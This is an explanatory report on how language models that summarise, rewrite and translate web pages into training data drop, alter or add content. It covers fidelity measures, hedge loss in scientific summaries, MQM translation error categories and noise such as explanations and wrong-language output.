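# Information loss and translation error when language models summarise and translate text into training data

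## How do language models turn existing text into training data, and what can go wrong?

A large language model learns from text in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a dataset of up to trillions of tokens, and so acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to requests, using a much smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers and pairs of answers that raters have ranked.

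For years, developers pretrained language models on text written by people, mostly web pages. They now also generate training text, commonly by having a language model write a new version of an existing document, such as a paraphrase, a summary, a list of questions and answers or a translation. The existing document is the source document, the model that writes the new version is the generator, and the model that trains on the result is the student model. Original text is text that reaches the student without passing through a generator.

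### Why developers rewrite and translate

Good web text is running short. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI Team, 2025) describes a "data wall": past a few trillion tokens, pages dense with information become so scarce that collecting more of the web brings little. Filtering makes the shortage worse. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2025) filtered 72 billion tokens of lightly cleaned web pages with a standard quality classifier and had 7.2 billion left. Some of the discarded text was useful, since a good recipe or explanation often sits on a page full of menus, advertisements and bad grammar. Yu and Xiong then rewrote the whole pool with a generator they had trained for the purpose and kept the best-scoring output. Of the rewrites they kept, 63.5% came from pages that had failed the filter.

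Some developers instead have a model write new text without a source document. The DatologyAI Team objects that this requires a strong, expensive generator, and that the output is narrow in range and includes invented content. In rewriting, the source document supplies the topic and the facts, so a small, cheap generator can do the job. The team says rewriting had become the dominant approach by 2025, and names Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers report using it or benefiting from it.

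Translation addresses a different shortage, because most languages have far less text online than English. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) translated one large sample of English web pages into 36 languages. Its Maltese portion is 182 times the size of the Maltese portion of HPLT 3.0, the largest comparable collection of web text, but HPLT's German and Spanish portions are five to six times larger than those of MultiSynt/MT. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA translated web pages from other languages into English to obtain more good English text, then rewrote the best of them. NVIDIA also translated post-training data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), converting English examples in mathematics, code and science into Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

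### From source document to student model

A pipeline begins with a pool of documents and a rule for choosing among them. Some developers rewrite the best pages to get more training data from them, while others rewrite mediocre pages to make them usable. Yu and Xiong rewrote every document and sorted the results afterwards.

The next step is to split the text, because generators accept only so much at once and some translation models handle only a single sentence. Idahl and colleagues ran one set of such models by cutting each document into sentences, translating them and putting the document back together. Hugging Face, an AI company that publishes open datasets, made its FineTranslations dataset from chunks of up to 512 tokens, with a sliding window that carried some context from one chunk to the next, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FineTranslations, a Trillion-Token Multilingual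 Parallel Text Dataset*. Splitting can cause errors by removing context that the generator needs. A German translation of "It was known as the Dardanelles Campaign" needs *er* if "it" is the attack and *sie* if "it" is the peninsula, and a generator can't tell which from the sentence alone. NVIDIA's team found quality problems in data that it had translated line by line, and switched to a generator that takes a whole training example at once. A cruder method is to cut off the end of a long document. Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, did this to documents too long for their summarising model, so nothing in the missing part could reach the summary.

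The developer then prompts the generator. Yu and Xiong write this step as a function, and with $G$ for the generator it reads

$$x' = G(p, x)$$

where $x$ is the source document (or a chunk of it), $p$ is the prompt and $x'$ is the new version. For a dedicated translation model, $p$ may be little more than the name of the target language. The equation hides two things. Generators usually pick their words partly at random, so the same $p$ and $x$ can give a different $x'$ on each run. And $G$ brings its own training with it: a claim in $x'$ may come from the source, or from whatever $G$ learned long before it met the source.

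The wording of the prompt $p$ matters a great deal. Yu and Xiong instruct their generator to delete navigation bars, advertisements and generic footers, to keep anything informative even if it is only loosely related to the topic, and to add no claims that the original lacks. ReWire, an earlier method that they compare with their own, instructs its generator to write an "improved response" that has more in-depth reasoning and is no shorter than the original. If the source is only five short lines, a generator following that instruction has to add material that the source doesn't contain.

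Pipelines can chain these steps. Wang and colleagues had one model summarise each English document in a sentence and another translate the sentence, or

$$x'' = G_2(p_2, G_1(p_1, x))$$

The translation model $G_2$ has no access to $x$, so it cannot restore anything that $G_1$ left out.

The developer then filters the new versions by scoring each with a quality function $Q$ and keeping those at or above a threshold, $Q(x') \geq \tau$. Such a filter can reward clear, well-organised prose, but it cannot detect a changed date or a missing paragraph because its only input is $x'$, not the source. It can also misjudge quality. After training of Nemotron 3 Nano had begun, NVIDIA's team discovered that its classifiers had given high scores to uninformative translated pages, including advertisements and everyday conversations. Format checks catch more mechanical damage, such as a translated record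 that no longer parses as a valid file.

Finally, the developer mixes the surviving output with original text and trains the student model. Yu and Xiong combined 7.2 billion tokens of rewritten text with the 7.2 billion original tokens that had passed the filter. They then trained students of 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens, or two passes through the mixture.

### Omissions, contradictions, unsupported additions and translationese

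Some loss is intended. One page in Yu and Xiong's appendix lists five facts about Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula that British and colonial forces attacked in 1915, including the campaign's other name, the number of deaths for each of five nationalities, and the Allied withdrawal. The page also contains a "Related Ads" label, a notice from the comment software and a long run of technical data from the web crawler. A generator should drop all of this extra material.

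The boundary is less clear on other pages. Yu and Xiong's generator removed the library links from a philosophy abstract, along with the DOI that would let a reader find the paper. On a page of interview questions, it turned an answer that began "i THINK" into a flat statement. The answer was correct, but the writer's doubt was part of the page's content.

Unintended damage takes three main forms, and all three appear in the versions of the Gallipoli page that Yu and Xiong produced with several generators. An *omission* is a key point (one separately checkable statement in the source) that the new version leaves out. One generator replaced all the death tolls with a remark that the text "provides a detailed account of the casualties". Yu and Xiong had trained this generator to score well on a quality classifier, and it had learned an academic tone that the classifier rewards.

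A *contradiction* is a key point that the new version reverses or alters. For example, one version changes 43,000 British deaths in the source to 43,000 British casualties. In military use, casualties include the wounded, so the new sentence understates the losses. Yu and Xiong's own generator, the most faithful in their comparison, made the same substitution.

An *unsupported addition* is a claim in the new version that the source does not support. ReWire's version of the page begins its account of the war with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, who is not mentioned in the source. Yu and Xiong describe their method as strictly adhering to the original, but its text on Gallipoli says the Allies withdrew "despite initial advances", and the source mentions no advances.

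Translation can produce all of these, and it can also produce *translationese*, the systematic ways in which translated text differs from text first written in the same language. For example, a Spanish translation from English may repeat the pronouns *él* and *ella* in sentence after sentence where a Spanish writer would leave them out. The passage can read as foreign even if every sentence is grammatical and accurate. Idahl and colleagues separate this from a related problem of content, which is that an English page keeps its English names, places and cultural assumptions however well someone translates it.

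A little notation makes fidelity, meaning how far the output says what the source says, more exact. Take the key points of $x$ that the developer wants to keep, and let $s$, $o$ and $c$ be the shares of them that $x'$ supports, omits and contradicts. Then

$$s + o + c = 1$$

Yu and Xiong measured these shares on 30,000 documents, and their trained generator reached $s = 0.95$. The sum does not include additions. ReWire's Gallipoli text preserves all five facts, so it would score $s = 1$ even though it adds an archduke, several battles and Winston Churchill's resignation. Finding additions requires a second check of whether $x$ supports each claim in $x'$.

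Generators often produce unfaithful output when they haven't been trained to avoid it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), an off-the-shelf generator with one billion parameters reformatted a sample of 1,000 web documents, and only 34.8% of its output was faithful. After training that rewarded faithfulness, the same generator reached 96.1%.

### Fidelity, truth and usefulness

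A rewrite can be faithful to its source and still be false, because fidelity only measures agreement between the two texts. If the Gallipoli page had wrongly dated the attack to 1916, a perfect rewrite would repeat the error. A rewrite can also add a true fact that its source doesn't support. ReWire's text correctly dates the start of the campaign to 19 February 1915, when the naval bombardment began, but the source gives only the year. A generator that Yu and Xiong trained without any reward for faithfulness gave the date as 19 May, which is wrong. The source alone isn't enough to tell which date is correct.

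For this reason, some developers concentrate on choosing their sources. The company PleIAs and its academic partners built a corpus called SYNTH from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and in *It's All Training* (2026) they warn that unverified errors from a generator can enter training data. Their method ties each factual question and answer to a Wikipedia passage and expands every passage a hundredfold, so a mistake in one passage can recur in up to a hundred training examples.

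Usefulness is a third quality, which developers measure on the student model, usually by its scores on standard tests. It can differ from both of the others. Yu and Xiong suggest that ReWire's additions help students slightly on tests of world knowledge, because a generator with 70 billion parameters adds facts that the source did not contain. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, found that a generator that often left its worked solutions unfinished produced better students than one with tidier output. A developer who looks only at student scores may therefore not find out how much of the source was lost, and a student may learn very little from a perfectly faithful rewrite of a dull page.

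### How much text goes through generators

Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to turn web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematical problems and lists of frequently asked questions. Their dataset, FinePhrase, has 1.35 billion samples. Company pipelines are larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a 20-trillion-token mix. In curating the data, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text. If all 8 trillion went into the mix, they made up around two fifths of it. OPUS's *transweb-edu v1syn* is an earlier translated dataset related to MultiSynt/MT. It starts from English web pages selected for their educational value, whereas MultiSynt/MT starts from pages that scored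 highest on a general quality classifier.

| Dataset | What the generator did | Size in tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePhrase | Rewrote web pages in four formats | 486 billion | Niklaus and colleagues |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, new rewritten portion | Rewrote web pages with five prompts | 2.1 trillion | *Nemotron 3 Nano* |
| Trinity Large, web portion | Rewrote web pages in varied styles and formats | about 6.5 trillion | Sirovatka and colleagues |
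| TransWeb-Edu | Translated English pages into 36 languages | 962.5 billion | OPUS |
| FineTranslations | Translated pages from more than 500 languages into English | over 1 trillion | InfoQ |
| MultiSynt/MT | Translated English pages into 36 languages | about 4.8 trillion | Idahl and colleagues |

People can read only a tiny fraction of this text. MultiSynt/MT begins with 155 million English documents. To choose a translation system, Idahl and colleagues asked one native speaker of each of seven languages to rate six systems on the same ten documents, for a total of 420 translations. They present this as a small probe for picking a system, not as a validation of the corpus.

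## What do models drop or change when they summarise or rewrite a text?

A rewriting pass can lose information even when the generator makes no mistakes. If a developer asks for a 150-token summary of a 3,000-token page, a perfect generator would still have to drop most of the page. Other losses depend on how the developer splits the document and words the prompt, and on tendencies the generator acquired in its own training.

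### Too little room, too much text

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of what a length limit costs. Suppose a source has $n$ key points, the output has room for $L$ tokens, and stating one point takes about $k$ tokens. Then the share of points that the output supports is at most

$$s \leq \frac{L}{kn}$$

If a text makes 30 points and each takes 15 tokens to state, a 150-token summary has room for ten and omits about two thirds of them. A skilled writer can fit in slightly more by merging points. Which points the summary keeps depends on what the model treats as important, and many prompts give no guidance on that.

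Some prompts cap the number of items in the output instead of its length. Niklaus and colleagues reprint NVIDIA's Diverse QA Pairs prompt, which tells the generator to write up to eight questions about a text and answer them. Any fact that the questions and answers don't cover is lost, however long the text is.

Models also drop content when the task is only to reword it. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 hospital documents in which a rule-based program had marked 9,184 findings, such as "possible pneumonia". Each model wrote a concise handover summary for clinicians and, separately, a plain-language version for patients. The summaries kept 50–55% of the marked findings. The patient versions kept only 33–48%, although they were supposed to preserve the meaning. Part of that gap may come from how Du and colleagues counted findings. They searched each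 output for the name of the finding, its variants and phrases with the same code in a medical vocabulary, and this search can miss an explanation in everyday words.

Models lose more information when the input is long. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) described WRAP, an early rewriting method that later pipelines built on, in which a seven-billion-parameter model paraphrased web text in four styles. The model often lost information when given more than 300 tokens at a time, a little over 200 words, so the researchers capped every piece at that length. The paper reports this as an observation and does not give a rate. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones can probably handle longer inputs. The likely cause still applies, though. A model that writes about 400 tokens regardless of input length can keep most of a 500-token page but very little of a 5,000-token one.

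The 300-token cap reduces one kind of loss but adds to another, because the generator rewrites each piece without access to the others. A 3,000-token page becomes ten pieces. As in translation, a pronoun can end up in a different piece from the noun it stands for. Harder cases include a definition in the first piece that governs a term in the sixth, or a footnote in the last piece that excludes one country from every figure above it. Each rewritten piece can be perfectly faithful to its own input, with $s = 1$, and still mislead because the qualification is in a different piece.

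### What common prompts tell the generator to keep

Niklaus and colleagues print the full prompts from several developers. Four of the five prompts in the table come from Nemotron-CC, a web dataset for which NVIDIA rephrased two trillion tokens. The fifth, Summarize, comes from *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, in which DatologyAI tested whether plain summaries of web pages could match text that a large model writes from scratch.

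| Prompt | What the generator must keep | What it may discard | Ban on additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill | Crucial information, important values, technical terms, examples, reasoning and evidence | Whatever is not crucial | Yes |
| Extract Knowledge | Facts from a list of academic and professional subjects, with examples, reasoning and evidence | Anything without useful facts or knowledge | Yes, and on altered details |
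| Knowledge List | Facts, concrete details, key concepts, important numbers | Everything else | In effect: the source must support each point |
| Wikipedia | The same content, by implication | Not stated | No |
| Summarize | Not stated | Not stated | No |

Distill protects the most, but its two requirements conflict. The generator has to condense the text while keeping nearly everything that makes a text long, and it has no target length to show how far to condense.

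NVIDIA's Extract Knowledge prompt is narrower than its name suggests. It lists the subjects to focus on, from the humanities and engineering to law, business and agriculture. A history page such as the one on Gallipoli fits that list, but a good recipe, a local news item or someone's account of looking after a sick parent fits badly, and a model that follows the prompt closely may drop much of it.

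Knowledge List can lose the reasoning that connects facts. An argument that a bridge failed because the builders used cheap steel can become two items, one about the failure and one about the steel. Both items are true to the source, but neither includes the claim that the steel caused the failure.

NVIDIA's Wikipedia prompt is almost word for word the one that Maini and colleagues wrote for WRAP's middle style. Theirs was meant for "the following paragraph", in a pipeline that never sent more than 300 tokens at a time. NVIDIA's version also asks for a "diverse" paraphrase, which gives the generator more freedom to depart from the original wording, and it does not forbid new claims. Whether such a prompt preserves the content depends almost entirely on the generator's default behaviour.

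Summarize is the simplest of the five. Besides asking for a summary, it only sets rules for presentation: the summary must stand alone, make no reference to the text and start without preamble. The ban on referring to the text can remove attributions. If a surgeon's blog post argues that an operation is overused, the summary can easily state this as fact. It is also hard to write a summary that stands alone when the passage comes from the middle of a document, because the passage may not include a name that the summary needs.

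None of the five prompts mentions hedges, uncertainty or who holds an opinion. The Distill prompt comes closest, since it tells the model to keep supporting evidence. The Extract Knowledge prompt forbids altering details, which would cover a hedge if the model treated the word "may" as a detail.

### Formats and gaps that call for invention

Some prompts require content that many pages don't contain. For the maths format in FinePhrase, Niklaus and colleagues instruct the generator to turn a document into a word problem that needs several steps of arithmetic, with a worked solution. They print the result for a web page about Paul Revere Williams, a black architect in Los Angeles who designed homes for film stars. The generator asked who Williams was and why he mattered, and answered with a short biography that contained no calculation. It said that he became the first black member of the American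 Institute of Architects in 1923, designed more than 2,500 buildings, some 2,000 of them in Los Angeles, and died in 1980. The page supplied numbers for one subtraction, but hardly for a problem with several steps.

A generator in this position can ignore the format, as here, or follow it and make something up. Niklaus and colleagues audited 10,000 maths outputs from each of six generators. Of the outputs from SmolLM2, the generator they used for FinePhrase, 23.0% contained no digits. The share without a calculation is probably higher, because outputs like the Williams biography contain digits only in dates. Only 0.1% of Qwen 3's outputs lacked a digit. Its representative sample calculates how many turns a disc makes in five minutes at 120 turns a minute. A student could learn almost nothing about the source page from that multiplication, whatever the page's topic. Some of the generators'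 equations were also wrong, with 78.9% correct for Qwen 3 and 57.3% for SmolLM2.

Niklaus and colleagues also ran the Williams page through their other three prompts, and the format affected which details survived. The FAQ version contains no questions, but it keeps his birth in 1894, his curved staircases and the fact that many of his houses stood in neighbourhoods closed to people of colour. The table version keeps a list of famous clients and nothing else about his career. The answer beneath the table names Danny Thomas, who is not in the table, although the prompt requires the answer to come from it.

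The table and the tutorial also both present Ellen DeGeneres as a client, which appears to be an error because she was born in 1958 and Williams died in 1980. The page probably named her as a later owner of one of his houses, since the question under the table refers to celebrities who "used and appreciated" his designs in their homes. If so, the generator merged owners with clients. A student model trained on all four versions gets more of the page than any single version holds, but it also gets this mistake twice.

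Even when the format fits the source, a model may fill gaps with new material. In their FAQ prompt, Niklaus and colleagues tell the generator to "extract or infer" the questions a reader would have, and a reader can have questions that the page never answers. Given an article on heart monitors for children, the generator wrote ten questions and answered the last by saying that some insurance plans cover the devices. The paper gives the article's location in a web crawl but not its text, so this claim may be in the source, though it reads like a safe sentence a model could write about any medical device. The same FAQ gives a circular description of cardiac output, as stroke volume and cardiac output combined, when it is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate. An article for medical readers is unlikely to get that wrong, so the generator probably introduced the error.

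### Hedges, exceptions and the scope of a claim

A subtler kind of loss keeps the topic but changes the strength of the claim. For example, a model can rewrite "In a trial with 40 nurses, night shifts may have raised blood pressure" as "Night shifts raise blood pressure." This drops the sample size, the hedge and the past tense, turning a tentative result about 40 people into a general claim. The rewrite counts as a contradiction even though it doesn't reverse any fact.

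In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) counted generalised conclusions in 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 were of full medical articles. The study classed a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category with no number or quantifier (such as "parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

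Peters and Chin-Yee had models summarise 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. The paper's headline rates subtract the original 20, and for these three models they ranged from 26% to 73% across three prompts. ReWire's developers used LLaMA 3.3 70B, which had the highest rate, to write about 400 billion tokens of pretraining text.

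Summaries by Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between them. This is weak reassurance because the sample had 100 abstracts, and 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained a generalised conclusion, twice as many as the abstracts did.

One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original conclusion was that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were taking certain other drugs, one weekly injection at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses, the comparison with placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it adds the word "safe", which is not in the original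 conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 medical articles by three of the models with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

The measure is strict and counts changes that many readers would accept, such as "did not result in" becoming "does not significantly increase" in a sentence about coffee and heartbeats. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. Some of these shifts matter little to a person who reads the summary beside the abstract. But a student model is trained only on the summary, and if thousands of summaries present single-trial results as general truths, the training text doesn't show which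 claims rest on one trial.

Newer models still change the strength of claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked whether a rewrite keeps the degree of certainty in its source. With $x$ for the source and $x'$ for the rewrite, as before, they define

$$\delta = c(x') - c(x)$$

where $c$ is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive $\delta$ means that the rewrite sounds surer than the source. Nobody can read $c$ off a text directly, so Belem and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without knowing which was the original. Its verdicts matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical single rater's did. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, so any individual verdict is shaky and the overall rates deserve more trust.

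Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences that reported scientific findings. The models changed how certain the findings sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases, and in 44% to 75% when asked to write in the style of a newspaper. Human journalists did so in 24% of cases, although they were not working under the same instructions. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. LLaMA 3.3 70B changed certainty very often, but it raised and lowered it about equally on science and lowered it more often on radiology findings. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 56% of cases and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75%, but GPT-5.4 did no better than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano.

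The two studies had differing results on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overgeneralising were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that changes in certainty were 9% to 20% more common at temperature 0, and that most of these changes were towards greater certainty. The studies covered different models and different properties of the text, so both results can be right, and a developer can't assume that a low temperature keeps a rewrite faithful in every respect.

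Models did worse on the hospital documents. In Du and colleagues' study, they preserved the original level of certainty in 34–46% of the findings they kept. In another 38–45%, the certainty marker disappeared and the finding became a definite statement. Multiplying the share of findings kept by the share with the right certainty gives 11–24% kept with their original certainty. About a third of the marked findings are flat negatives, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so these figures combine lost hedges with lost negations. The program may also have missed some negatives that a model had only reworded.

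Instructions to be accurate had mixed effects. When Du and colleagues told models to rely only on the source and preserve hedged statements, the share of outputs with the right certainty rose in every test, to 63% at best. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of an overgeneralised summary nearly doubled. The first instruction may have worked better because it was more specific, but the studies also used different models and counted different errors.

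### Why claims become stronger

Models can recognise a hedge and still drop it. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash single excerpts and asked it to rate the certainty of each finding on a five-level scale, it was right 78% of the time. In its summaries, without the extra instruction, it preserved the level in 46% of the findings it kept. The errors therefore seem to come more from how the model rewrites than from a failure to detect hedges.

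One possible explanation is prior knowledge. A model may have seen a general scientific claim many times in training and reproduce the confident version it knows, whereas it can't have a familiar version of one patient's X-ray. Belem and colleagues found fewer changes in radiology sentences than in scientific ones, which fits this explanation. But when they collected each model's belief about each scientific claim, they found no meaningful link between belief and the change in certainty. That counts against the simple explanation that models strengthen whatever they believe, though a model could still reproduce familiar phrasing without any belief about whether the claim is true.

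*Generics in science communication* (2026) examines how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret broad scientific claims. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings of such claims by citing established knowledge, related findings or scientific consensus. If a model also treats a single study's conclusion as part of a wider literature when summarising it, it might leave out that study's limits.

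Post-training may be another cause. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers, so that training on their preferences teaches models to avoid careful qualification. Belem and colleagues consider the same explanation but note that the earlier evidence for it comes from question answering, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens in rewriting.

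Summaries can also lose minority views because the source gives them little space. An article may have nine paragraphs on the consensus about a treatment and one sentence on the two specialists who dissent. A model that selects by prominence will cut that sentence early, and the summary will then make the consensus look unanimous even though every statement in it is true. The studies of hedges and scope don't count this kind of loss. A check of key points would count it as an omission, but only if the list of key points included the dissent.

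Some caution may disappear from a text before a pipeline rewrites it. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts of machine-learning and language-processing papers from before and after the spread of ChatGPT. Hedging language fell by 22.8% while assertive language stayed stable, a pattern consistent with researchers using models to polish their prose. A pipeline can rewrite such abstracts faithfully and still pass on text from which an earlier model has removed hedges.

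### How often summaries add unsupported claims

*SciZoom* also measures whether short summaries of papers agree with longer ones. Entailment, where the longer text supports the shorter one, exceeded 89% for every model, and contradiction stayed below 0.4%. In the usual three-way scheme, the rest is neutral, meaning that the longer text neither supports nor contradicts the shorter one. Unsupported additions would fall in this category, which could be up to about a tenth of the total. The models named in the paper include Mistral-v0.1, Qwen-7B and Qwen2-7B, which are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. These models are closer to the small, cheap generators that pipelines tend to use.

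Belem and colleagues give a narrower rate for newer models. They had their five models paraphrase, simplify and summarise 500 whole abstracts, then compared the claims in the output with those in the source. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims, and it rose at least three times as often as it fell. They did not validate their judge for whole documents against human raters in the same way as their judge for single sentences. The rate also excludes new facts that a model adds to the source, such as ReWire's archduke.

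Neither measurement counts omissions. A one-line summary stating only that Paul Williams was an architect would score as fully supported, with no contradictions or additions, though it leaves out his buildings, his clients and the racism he faced. Belem and colleagues can compare certainty only where a claim has a counterpart in the output, so dropped claims don't affect their rate. Peters and Chin-Yee's count also misses omissions, since a summary that leaves out the main finding has no conclusion to overgeneralise. A developer who selects rewrites for a low rate of unsupported claims will therefore tend to favour short outputs, which have less room for additions.

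## What mistakes do models make when they translate training data?

Translation, like rewriting, can lose a hedge or drop a paragraph. It also creates its own problems, because the model has to express the source in a language with different grammar and habits of speech. Some of the source, such as code, may need to stay unchanged.

### The error categories of MQM

Translators and researchers commonly describe errors with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from 2013. An annotator marks the exact words that are wrong, assigns them a category and rates the error as minor or major. Evaluators can weight the marks by severity to score a whole translation. Most projects use a shortened list of categories. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses nine for accuracy, which concerns meaning, and six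 for fluency and style. The table applies the main categories to the sentence "Her sibling limped home before noon on Friday", with each faulty translation translated back into English.

| Category | What goes wrong | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | The meaning changes | Her sibling limped home after noon on Friday |
| Omission | Content disappears | Her sibling limped home on Friday |
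| Addition | New content appears | Her sibling limped home in the rain before noon on Friday |
| Under-translation | The wording is too vague | Her sibling went home before noon on Friday |
| Over-translation | The wording is too specific | Her brother limped home before noon on Friday |
| Fluency error | The meaning survives in faulty or unnatural language | Her sibling limp to home before noon at Friday |

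Omission means the same in MQM as it does for summaries, addition corresponds to unsupported addition, and a mistranslation is usually a contradiction. Under-translation is harder to match to a summary error. "Her sibling went home" is true whenever the source is true, so a check of key points may pass it even though the translation no longer mentions the limp. The remaining accuracy categories cover words left in the source language, words in a third language, phrases that describe the wrong thing, and names or terms that the translator should have left untranslated.

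A major error changes the meaning or misleads the reader, while a minor one leaves the meaning largely intact. The same change can be major or minor, depending on the text. Thellmann and colleagues found a Danish sentence in which a boy lives "3 km" from his school, where the English has 2 miles. Two miles is 3.2 km, so the change would hardly matter in a story, but the sentence comes from an arithmetic problem, where it changes the answer.

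That sentence is from a set of English tests for language models that the commercial service DeepL translated into 20 European languages. Professional translators checked 25 items in each of nine languages and marked about six errors per item, covering 11% of the text. GPT-5.2, the model whose marks came closest to theirs, found at least one error in about 63% of the items in a larger sample. Many errors were serious. A French history question dated a period to before the common era instead of 600–1450 CE. A French medical question about a boy who had grown breasts referred to the patient as a woman, which changes the diagnosis. A Danish legal case gave an area of land as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, about two and a half times as much. One German question copied a mistake from the English, which had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets".

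Error counts like these are approximate. Thellmann and colleagues had one translator per language, so they could not measure agreement between translators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators found the detailed MQM categories hard to apply. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions.

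### Commentary, refusals and the wrong language

Unlike dedicated translation systems, general-purpose language models have also learned to converse, and they may explain their word choices, offer alternatives, refuse, or reply to the text. In *TransClean*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) call any output that isn't part of the translation "translation noise", and they measured it in 12 open models. They gave the models 66,000 source sentences, 3,000 for each of 22 language pairs, from sources such as TED talks and Swiss government texts, and used three prompts. The simplest contained only the names of the two languages and the sentence, another asked the model to translate, and the strictest also told it to "only output the target text".

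The table gives the share of outputs that a simple program flagged as noisy. The program flagged an output if it contained English phrases typical of explanations, or if a language-identification tool was at least 60% confident that the output was in the wrong language.

| Model | Language names only | "Translate" | "Translate" and output only the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
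| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 60.7% | not tested | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 26.8% | 15.9% | 4.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% |
| Tower+ 72B | 5.2% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 4.7% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 3.5% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
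| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Adding a few words to the prompt removed nearly all of Gemma's noise, but T5Gemma still failed about one time in six, mostly by writing in the wrong language. With the strictest prompt, nine very different models had noise rates between 3.2% and 4.2%. Some of these cases may be false alarms, since a correct translation can contain a word such as "explanation". The program that detects noise can also miss some, because it searches only for English phrases.

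Qian and Scherrer then had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the 792,000 outputs from the most basic prompt into recurring patterns, and checked the patterns by hand. Explanations made up about a third of the noise, alternative translations 15% and off-topic replies 12%. Text in the wrong language and output in two languages made up about 7% each, and most of the rest was formatting, such as an opening line announcing the translation. These shares are estimates, though a second model ranked the patterns in a similar order. Explanations can also introduce factual claims. One model translated a short phrase about a funeral concerto into Chinese and added a note that it might refer to Tchaikovsky's Piano Concerto No. 1, a guess that would be an unsupported addition in training data.

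Noise is easier to detect than to remove. The TransClean benchmark pairs 9,900 noisy or clean examples with clean versions for comparison. Qian and Scherrer built 8,800 of them from human translations, adding artificial noise to most, and the other 1,100 are real model outputs. Every method they tried recognised more than 96% of the real outputs as noisy. The best method, which asked a Qwen model to pick out the translation, recovered the exact clean text in only 52% of them. Exact matching is a strict test, since one changed comma counts as a failure. Cleaning can also damage good translations. Aya Expanse reworded about 40% of those that were already clean.

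A pipeline can instead discard a bad output and try again. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes doing this while translating educational English web pages into Spanish with GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. After the retries, a filter removed documents that did not begin in Spanish, which caught refusals and leaked reasoning. It also removed translations shorter than a fifth of the source or more than ten times as long. A translation missing two thirds of its source would still pass these length limits.

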